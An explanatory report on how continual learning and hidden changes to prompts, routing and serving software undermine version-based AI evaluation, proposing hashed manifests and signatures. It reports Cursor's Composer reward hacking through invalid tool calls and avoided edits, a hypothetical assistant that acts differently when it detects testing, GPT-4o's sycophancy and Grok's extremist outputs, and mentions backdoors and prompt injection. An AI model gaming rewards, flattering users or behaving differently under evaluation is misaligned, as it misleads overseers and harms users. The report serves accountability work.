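# Defining an accountable model version when AI systems learn continuously in deployment

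## Why a version name no longer identifies what was evaluated

Evaluators, customers and regulators identify AI systems by the version names developers release them under. "GPT-4-0613", for example, is one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4. An evaluation report on a version records what the system could do, what it refused to do and how often it failed when tested. A version is accountable, roughly, when someone can establish what it consisted of, which tests it passed and who answers for its behaviour. This is manageable while the system stays the same but becomes hard under continual learning, which is any process by which a deployed system changes its later behaviour in response to its use.

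### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Most large language models have reached the public in the same way. The developer trains the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its outputs for a given input. The developer then stops adjusting the weights and saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. Testers evaluate it with benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). Then the developer deploys the checkpoint.

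In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez (2026) describes a government evaluator who receives a model, runs a suite of tests on it and writes a report, after which the model is either released or not. The report applies to the product only because the weights are frozen, which keeps the model in use identical to the one tested. Developers update their models by collecting feedback, training a successor, evaluating it and swapping it in, and the old report holds until the next swap. Barez adds that outsiders have little view of how often swaps happen, so even under this arrangement users can't be certain that today's model is the same as yesterday's.

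Using a version name to identify what was evaluated relies on two assumptions, which *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls temporal invariance and user invariance. Under the first, the same input should produce the same distribution of outputs next month as today; under the second, it should produce the same distribution for every customer. A keynote at a 2025 conference on lifelong learning, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, made the point that many alignment techniques similarly presuppose a single static base model.

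### What can change while the weights stay fixed

A language model bases its answer on everything in its context window, the text it processes at one time. The user's question is usually a small part of that text. It comes after any earlier turns of the conversation and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the business that runs the service. Many systems also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents or memories outside the model. Software searches the store for passages related to the question and pastes them into the context window. Chatbot "memory" works in much the same way, except that the system itself writes the entries, as notes on earlier conversations.

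Suppose a shop's assistant answers questions about refunds by fetching the current policy document. On Tuesday a manager replaces the document, and on Wednesday the assistant gives the opposite answer. The weights and the version name are the same on both days, but the deployed state has changed. The deployed state is everything that determines how the system responds at a given moment, including weights, prompts, data stores, tools, settings and serving software.

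Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where the adaptation happens and how long it lasts.

| Level | What changes in use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over between queries | A model that answers each query separately |
| In-context (CL1) | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A long chat in which earlier turns colour later answers |
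| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, retrieval stores, files an agent keeps |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or the structure of the agent | Across sessions | A model that keeps training on its own use |

The levels combine, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. In-context learning is limited to one user's session, but an operator can run storage-based or parameter-based learning either separately for each user or centrally. When learning is central, what one customer does changes what later customers get.

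Their notation makes the difficulty precise. Call each separate conversation a session *s* and each exchange within it a turn *t*. After turn *t* of session *s* the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which may include past inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. An update rule moves the state forward using the input $x_{s,t}$, the output $y_{s,t}$ and whatever feedback $r_{s,t}$ the environment returns; which parts of the state can move depends on the level. The system draws its response to any input $x$ from the distribution

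$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x).$$

In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every session and turn, so the distribution of responses depends only on $x$. An evaluation before release samples from $p(\cdot \mid z_{0,0}, x)$. If the system learns during deployment, users get responses drawn from $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, and the evaluation results apply to those responses only to the extent that the two distributions stay close.

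The state is far too large to inspect directly, and it can't be compared between systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it as a behavioural profile, $b_{s,t}$, which consists of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing or being honest). They want evaluators to study how this profile changes over time. Copies of a single release change in different ways as they interact with different users, so at any moment a version name can refer to as many states as there are users.

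### Cursor's five-hour checkpoints

The best-documented commercial case of weights changing through live use comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor. It began with a feature named Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the method in September 2025. Tab was then handling over 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or ignored suggestion carried information about quality. Cursor turned that information into a reward, a number that training tries to increase. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

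$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 25%. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion when acceptance is at least that likely and otherwise stays silent. The Tab model that came out of the full method, with a more complicated reward, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Frequent deployment is part of the mathematics here. Cursor used a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the weights $\theta$ from the standard identity

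$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\, R(c,a)\big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ given the code $c$, and $R$ is the reward. The average runs over actions that the current model takes. After one update the data in hand come from the previous model, and the estimate is no longer sound. To get fresh, "on-policy" data the company has to put the new checkpoint in front of users and watch what they do. For Tab, each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

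In March 2026 Cursor reported that it was doing something similar with Composer, its model for larger programming jobs, in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, gave the reason. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is not. Live use supplies real people. Each cycle runs as follows:

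1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction.
2. Data pipelines condense those responses into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint against its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
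5. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live and the next cycle starts from it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor served these checkpoints behind "Auto", the setting that lets the editor pick the model, so a programmer had no reason to notice a change. The company said only that it could ship as often as every five hours, which would put at most 432 different sets of weights into use over ninety days.

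Cursor measured the benefit on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues published no sample sizes or margins of error, though the gains are plausible for a product with this much traffic. All three metrics measure usefulness or speed, so they would not reveal a change in, say, the model's willingness to write malicious code.

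The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, where training raises the reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer could therefore avoid the penalty for failing a task by issuing an invalid call, and training pushed it toward doing so on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

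In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model was not penalised for code it didn't write. Over successive updates, it asked more clarifying questions and put off risky edits. Some of that is desirable when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function reversed the incentive to avoid edits, and without intervention the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor changed the reward function, and that share stabilised.

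Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to sustain in live training than in simulation, because real users complain when a model stops doing its job, which turns each hack into a bug report. This is partly right, but it covers only behaviour that users notice and dislike. They also credit production monitoring, not the evaluation suites, with catching the drop in editing. A check that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can easily miss a gradual decline. For example, a hypothetical loss of 0.2% per update would probably pass any test for significant regressions, but it would add up to nearly 6% after thirty updates, or about six days at the full rate.

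Cursor's loop does not fit neatly into the usual categories. Each checkpoint stays fixed while it is in service, and Cursor evaluates each update before releasing it, so in a sense this is the usual sequence of training, testing and release, only much faster. Cursor can know which weights it tested. But if an outside evaluator needs three weeks to test Composer, Cursor may have released a hundred newer checkpoints by the time the report is ready. The company also said in March that it was exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would put several sets of weights into service at the same time.

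### How far the practice has spread

Cursor's publications don't make clear whether it still runs the loop. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the company's research team, divides training into continued pretraining, to deepen the model's knowledge of code, and large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, covers synthetic tasks and a new form of textual feedback but doesn't mention live updates. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes conventional stages of training for that month's jointly built model, as does the company's description of Grok 4.7 in late November. Cursor's help pages show that Composer stayed on offer alongside Grok 4.6. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor took the name Grok Build on 30 November. The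 company has not announced an end to live retraining in any of these sources, so a customer who uses Composer in December 2026 can't tell from the name whether its weights have changed since the morning.

The practice looks rare elsewhere. In 2025 the Tab team wrote that most other providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. In February 2026 S&P Global noted that weights are typically frozen in use, and that when a deployed model appears to "learn", this is usually the effect of its prompt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* makes the same point about frontier models, whose weights do not change when a user praises them in a chat session. In May 2026 Pacchiardi and colleagues classed in-context learning and memory as already widely used, and weight modification after deployment as a subject of research. One example of that research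 is NVIDIA's test-time training, in which a model updates its weights as it reads a long text by training to predict each next word.

Security is one reason for holding back. An attacker can already hide instructions in a web page or document for an AI system to read, which is known as prompt injection, but the attack works only if the right system reads the page at the right time. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that if systems trained on what they read, an attacker could plant a backdoor in the weights and wait for the model to gain access to something valuable, such as payments. Enough well-meant updates from ordinary users could also gradually undo a model's original training.

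Tools for updating models from live use are spreading. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* documents open-source software that reproduces a Cursor-style loop, from the user's decision to accept or reject an output through to an A/B test before full deployment. Other models change often, for reasons outsiders can't see. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that xAI's Grok 4.20 would get weekly upgrades, according to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on the blog of the shop BASENOR. Such an upgrade might be retraining on user data or a new system prompt. No developer of a leading general-purpose model appears to have published an account of updating its weights continuously from live use, but this is only weak evidence that none does so.

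### Barez's argument that evaluations expire

Barez's essay, published in January 2026 before the Composer report, uses a hypothetical coding assistant named CodeBot as its example. CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, which is close to how Tab already worked. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Users then work with CodeBot for six months.

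Security researchers discuss exploits with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploitation, though nobody intended that. Users push back on refusals, mostly in good faith, because they are professionals who need the answer. Updates that favour satisfied users make CodeBot a little less likely to refuse each time. It may also become more cautious when a query looks formal and systematic, like a test, in which case later evaluations mostly measure how it behaves when tested. All of this happens without anyone attacking the system. The evaluation has what Barez calls a half-life. The original report still accurately describes the checkpoint that the evaluators tested, but no one uses that checkpoint any more.

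Barez sees a problem with continuous testing. A system that learns from all its interactions also learns from the tests, and may get better at passing them without getting any safer. He also expects model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, to go out of date. Investigators of a harmful incident would have to ask whether the fault lay in the original training, in what the system learned in use, or in both. Version numbers would lose their natural boundaries, since it is not obvious whether a new version begins after a million interactions or ten million. His suggested remedies include limits on how far a system may drift before someone tests it again, logs of what it learned, a separation between stable and adaptable parts of the model, and continuous certification, though he regards none of them as fully developed.

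The argument identifies mechanisms but does not estimate how fast they work, which matters because an evaluation with a half-life of three years would be no great worry. Composer is useful evidence because ordinary use lowered its editing rate, an unintended change in behaviour large enough for Cursor to step in. Cursor has published nothing on refusals, which matter more for safety. Its A/B tests counted a drop in dissatisfied follow-ups as an improvement, and a user who argues with a refusal would presumably count as dissatisfied, so the pressure that Barez describes could well be present. The comparison with CodeBot counts against him, because CodeBot has no step between learning and serving, while Composer had an evaluation there. Barez also thought in January that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models.

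He also distinguishes changing weights from retrieving documents or remembering chats, which he does not count as continual learning. An operator can delete a harmful document from a retrieval store, but removing harmful patterns from the weights requires modifying the weights, and no reliable method for doing so exists. This contrast is fair as a point about repair but somewhat overstated, since an operator who has kept earlier checkpoints can go back to one and give up what the model has learned since.

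An evaluation can stop holding even if the weights never change. Suppose an assistant with memory stores a note that its user is a professional penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. The note enters the context window in every later session, and the assistant now answers requests it would have refused when it was evaluated. This is the erosion of refusals in Barez's example, and it happens without any change to the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that stored content biases what a system retrieves later and can reinforce itself, so the store may drift in a direction that nobody chose. Deleting an entry helps only if the operator knows which one is at fault and can find whatever the system wrote after reading it. Storage-based systems are already widely used, unlike Composer's kind of retraining, and for most products in 2026 changes to the store are the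 most likely reason for an evaluation to become outdated.

### A continuous tablet line

Drug manufacturers have had to certify the output of a process that does not stop for testing. Traditionally, they mix a large batch of powder, test it, press it into tablets and test those, pausing between steps. On a continuous line, raw powder goes in at one end while finished tablets come out at the other, for hours or days at a time.

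The line begins with feeders, one for the drug and one for each other ingredient. A feeder is a hopper on a scale with a turning screw at the bottom. A controller tracks the falling weight and adjusts the screw's speed to keep the flow steady. The flow still varies a little, particularly when someone refills the hopper. The powders drop into a blender, typically a horizontal tube in which rotating blades mix them and push them along. Some particles pass through faster than others, so the blender smooths out brief disturbances in the feed and spreads longer ones over a stretch of product. A sensor at or after the outlet estimates the proportion of drug in the blend.

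The blend then enters a tablet press, a rotating table with a ring of small cavities. Powder fills each cavity, and a pair of punches squeezes it into a tablet. A diverter valve after the press sends tablets either to the product container or to waste. When an upstream measurement moves outside its limits, the control system calculates when the affected powder will reach the valve as tablets and switches the valve to waste for that interval. The feeders, blender and press keep running throughout.

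## Recording everything that determines a system's behaviour

A tablet manufacturer can record which container of powder went into which feeder and how fast the blender and press were turning. The equivalent record for an AI system is a manifest, a dated document that identifies every component of a deployed state. Compiling one is awkward because the components belong to different people and change at rates ranging from a few times a year to several times a minute.

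### The components of a deployed state

| Component | What it does | Who can change it | How often it typically changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Determine the model's outputs for a given input | The developer | At each release; every few hours in a loop like Cursor's |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights that specialise the base model | The developer, or a customer who trains one | Whenever someone trains a new one |
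| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | The developer in its own apps, otherwise the business that runs the service | Every few days to months |
| Retrieval index | Makes stored documents searchable | The operator, and anyone who may edit the documents | Minutes to weeks |
| Embedding model | Turns text into numbers so that software can search by meaning | The operator | Rarely, since a change means rebuilding the index |
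| User memory | Carries notes from one conversation to the next | The system itself, and the user | In or after any conversation |
| Tools and permissions | Let the system act, for example by sending email | The operator, the user and the owners of connected services | As often as every step of a task |
| Filters | Block or flag certain inputs and outputs | Mostly the model's provider | At any time, often without notice |
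| Sampling settings | Control how random the output is | Whoever sends the request, within the provider's limits | With every request |
| Router | Picks which model answers | The provider | Its rules change now and then, its choice with every request |
| Serving software and hardware | Carry out the arithmetic | The provider | At any time |

An adapter usually adds to the base model's weights. For a matrix of base weights $W$, training produces two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the system computes with $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the base model and give each customer a separate adapter.

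A record of a system's documents is incomplete without the embedding model, which is easy to forget. This model converts each stored passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the closest passages. A different embedding model can therefore retrieve different passages for the same question from the same documents. Google lists Gemini Embedding and Gemini Embedding 2 as two separate models, and lists both separately from the models that write answers.

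An agent's tools can change in the middle of a job. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers have been able to replace the tool list of a running agent session since 30 October 2026. Some of the new tools take effect the next time the session calls the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave tools and permissions out of their low-dimensional behavioural profile because these matter in particular situations and don't average into a general trait. For example, an AI shop assistant that gains permission to issue refunds is as honest and capable as before, but its mistakes now cost the shop money.

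Sampling settings act on the last step of producing a token. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at $T=1$ and 99.3% at $T=0.2$. An evaluator who tests at a low temperature may never see an answer that users at a higher temperature get every day. Many systems also apply top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 99%. The caller cannot always choose these settings. For example, OpenAI accepts no custom temperature or top-p value for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

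Because of routing, the model that answers a user may not be the one they selected. According to the system prompt Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5, a user may have chosen Claude Fable 5 and reached Opus 5 instead. Safeguards on Fable 5 send queries on some sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity, to Opus 5, which is less capable. Anthropic reports that these safeguards take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they would affect a much larger share of a test suite on hacking. An outside evaluator who ran such a suite through the chat app could measure Opus 5 and report the result under the name Fable 5.

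### What providers' labels cover

Most businesses use a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. Each request includes a model name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which has one fixed set of weights, and others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For older Claude models, a name with a date in it is a snapshot, and a shorter name such as "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version. Names from the 4.6 generation onwards have no dates, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that these dateless names are not snapshots. The company promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an ID. The promise excludes the infrastructure around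 the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. This promise is narrower and more believable than the one in the earlier *Choosing a model*, which told customers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change.

OpenAI offers both aliases and dated names for fixed snapshots. It regularly moves the alias "chat-latest" to whatever model ChatGPT's subscribers are using, most recently on 7 October and 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. In January 2026 it pointed several audio and video aliases at newer snapshots and told customers which dated names would keep them on the old ones. An alias can also lag behind the newest snapshot. In the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point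 to the newest model*, a developer observed that "gpt-4o" still did not point to a snapshot released six months earlier. The same post quotes documentation in which OpenAI promises not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs.

Google divides its Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. "Latest" names are aliases, and Google emails customers two weeks before it changes what they point to. Google says stable models "usually don't change", which does not guarantee a fixed reference to customers who need one.

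Providers also withdraw snapshots. OpenAI will shut off API access to its dated GPT-5 models, including "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", on 10 December 2026. A developer using that snapshot in production could not tell from the notice whether the undated name would keep working, according to another forum post, *Clarification needed*. After a shutdown, customers and outside evaluators can no longer rerun an old test on the model it was written for, even if they recorded the model's exact name.

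OpenAI's API has returned a "system fingerprint", a short code that stands for the backend configuration behind a response, to help customers detect changes that the model's name does not show. Customers can also send a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in sampling. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* tells customers to expect "mostly" identical outputs when the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match. The fingerprint has a practical flaw as a version label. A developer reported in the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique* that four requests to one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, returned one fingerprint three times and a different one once. OpenAI was presumably running more than one configuration at once, so a new fingerprint does not necessarily mean that anything has changed.

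System prompts are easier to track, at least partly. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its chat apps with dates, so the software developer and blogger Simon Willison could show that a passage about rude users was added to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), although neither model's name changed. But Willison notes that the published text omits the tool descriptions, which the model also receives. When he asked Claude about a missing section, it listed further blocks that the app adds depending on which features are switched on, including memory, web search and file creation. A model's description of its own prompt isn't strong evidence, but Willison accepts this one, and it is consistent with the omission of the tool descriptions.

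### Changes under an unchanged name

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes to training, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

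OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to at least three combinations of weights and prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all under the same name.

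On 14 May 2025, Grok's reply bot on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI attributed the behaviour to the bot's prompt rather than its weights, saying that an unauthorised change to the prompt had bypassed code review. The company did not say who had made the change. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. xAI promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

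In July the bot praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement that blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had pulled in outdated instructions that stayed live for 16 hours. xAI identified the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the effect. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a statement also recorded in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, and Elon Musk had advertised an improved Grok a few days earlier. The public name was Grok throughout. Because the instructions arrived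 through code, a manifest should record the complete text that reaches the model, since a file of approved instructions may omit text that the software adds.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a month of poor answers in August and September 2025 to overlapping bugs in the company's serving software. None of the bugs involved a change to any model's weights or name.

The first bug appeared on 5 August, when the router began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of traffic across servers, made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user who was sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude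 Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

In late August, a faulty configuration on some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers. At about the same time, new sampling code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different steps of the calculation could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was excluded altogether. Engineers had removed an earlier workaround that hid the fault because they believed they had fixed its cause.

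Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change because the company had no clear way to match user reports with recent infrastructure changes. A dated manifest that covered routing would have put the change on a short list of possible causes. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, first gave public notice of the specific bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the first one appeared. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who found the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) the most interesting part and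 noted that the remedy was mostly more evaluations. His criticism seems fair for the compiler fault, but unit tests would have been less likely to catch the misrouting, which depended on how live servers were configured.

A 2026 case involved none of the weights, the API or the serving layer. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes three changes to the product built around its models:

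- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the code clear it on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

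Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the prompt instruction. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction went live on the day Opus 4.7 launched, so a programmer who switched models that day got new weights and a new prompt together and could not tell their effects apart. The changes did not affect businesses that called the same models through the API.

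In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into a form the model can process. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In effect, image results from those first three days no longer described the models with those names.

### How a manifest works

Names fail in these cases because somebody has to decide to change them. A manifest instead uses identifiers that change automatically. They are computed with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the most widely used, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files that share one. Even a tiny edit produces a very different hash.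 For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

To build a manifest, the operator:

1. saves each component as a file, including settings and permissions;
2. hashes each file;
3. writes the components' names and hashes in a fixed order;
4. hashes that list.

With $H$ for the hash function and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the components, the result is

$$h_{\text{top}} = H\big(\text{name}_1, H(c_1), \dots, \text{name}_n, H(c_n)\big).$$

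This top hash identifies the whole state. The date belongs beside it rather than in the list, where it would change the top hash every day even if the system stayed the same.

Suppose the shop's assistant for refund questions runs on the shop's own copy of an open model. On Tuesday, someone adds a line to the system prompt that limits answers to 100 words, much like the one in Claude Code. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

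| Component | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab |
| System prompt | 41d2f6e8 | **b95a03c7** |
| Refund documents | e08b772d | e08b772d |
| Embedding model | 5f63c41a | 5f63c41a |
| Tools and permissions | 92ad1e50 | 92ad1e50 |
| Sampling settings | 0b7f38d6 | 0b7f38d6 |
| Serving software | c4e915f2 | c4e915f2 |
| **Top hash** | 3ad87b19 | **f6204ce3** |

An auditor who compares the top hashes can see that something changed, and by reading down the list can see that it was the prompt. The weights are still the ones the evaluators tested. If the shop deletes the line on Wednesday and restores the prompt down to the last space, the top hash goes back to 3ad87b19, and the auditor can confirm that the old state has returned.

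Rehashing every document in a large store after each edit would be wasteful, so the software arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes each document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. After an edit to one document, the software recalculates only the hashes on the path from that document to the top, about twenty for a million documents.

A company can also publish a hash without revealing what it stands for. A developer that wants to keep its system prompt secret could give an evaluator the hash on the day of the test. If an incident follows, investigators can ask for the prompt itself and check that it matches. (For something easy to guess, like a temperature setting, the developer would mix in a random string first. Otherwise anyone could hash the likely values until one fitted.)

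User memory and per-request settings are harder to include in a manifest. If each user has a separate memory, each user also has a separate top hash, which may change with every conversation. It is probably most practical to keep one manifest for the components that users share and a short supplement for each user. The manifest can identify the router's rules, but the router's choice for each request belongs in the request log.

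The bigger gap is that a shop that rents its model through an API has no access to the weights, so it can't hash them. It can record the model name, the date, any fingerprint the API returns, and hashes of its own prompt and documents, but it depends on the provider for the rest. The model names that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their customers are not hashes. A complete manifest for most commercial products would need contributions from at least two companies.

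### Signatures and bills of materials

A hash identifies a file but not where it came from. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site can also replace the hash printed beside it. To make such a swap detectable, the developer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a digital signature from the manifest. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for an altered manifest.

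In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an existing account and records the signature in a public log. The log makes it hard for anyone to backdate a signature or add one unnoticed.

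A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved exactly these files. It doesn't show that the model is safe or that the signer examined it. OpenAI could have validly signed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example. Signing would have been more useful against Grok's May incident, provided the serving software refused to load prompts that the review process hadn't signed. An employee who bypassed review would then have had no valid prompt to deploy.

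Signing also mainly helps people who have the files. A customer of a closed model receives only its answers, and a signature on the weights can't show that those weights produced them. Some processors can provide partial evidence by signing a measurement of the software they have loaded (remote attestation), but the customer must still trust the chip's maker and know which measurement to expect.

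An AI bill of materials describes what went into a system. The idea comes from software, where companies list the third-party code in a product so that they can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An entry can include a model's supplier, version, architecture, licence and hash, the data used in training, and the model it was adapted from. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, an operator can search its bills of materials for every model that was trained on it or adapted from one that was.

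These documents are only as reliable as their makers' declarations. A customer can check a hash against a file but cannot check an entry such as "licensed web text" in the same way. Companies also tend to write these documents at release, when a system that learns in use has only begun to accumulate its ingredients. A bill of materials that names a retrieval store as a component stays accurate as long as the store exists, even if the system has since written new material into it. To stay useful, the bill needs the store's current hash, so in practice it has to point to a manifest that someone keeps up to date.

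### The same bytes, different answers

The size of a change in a hash doesn't show how much the system's behaviour has changed. Converting the weights to another file format changes their hash completely but may leave every answer the same. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt changes the hash as much as adding the instructions that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts. If the top hash changes, the operator knows that the old evaluation covered a different state, but still has to test the system to find out whether the difference matters.

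Matching hashes are not conclusive either, because identical files can produce different answers. Most of the variation is deliberate, since the software picks tokens at random at ordinary temperatures. Fixing the seed, or setting the temperature so low that the software always picks the most likely token, should make the answers identical, but in practice the arithmetic still causes some variation.

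Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In bf16, the 16-bit format in Anthropic's compiler bug, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the format can't hold, and the computer rounds it back to 256. So

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

A language model performs billions of such additions for each token. To save time, the serving software processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the chip divides up the sums and the order in which it adds them. One customer's answer can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service.

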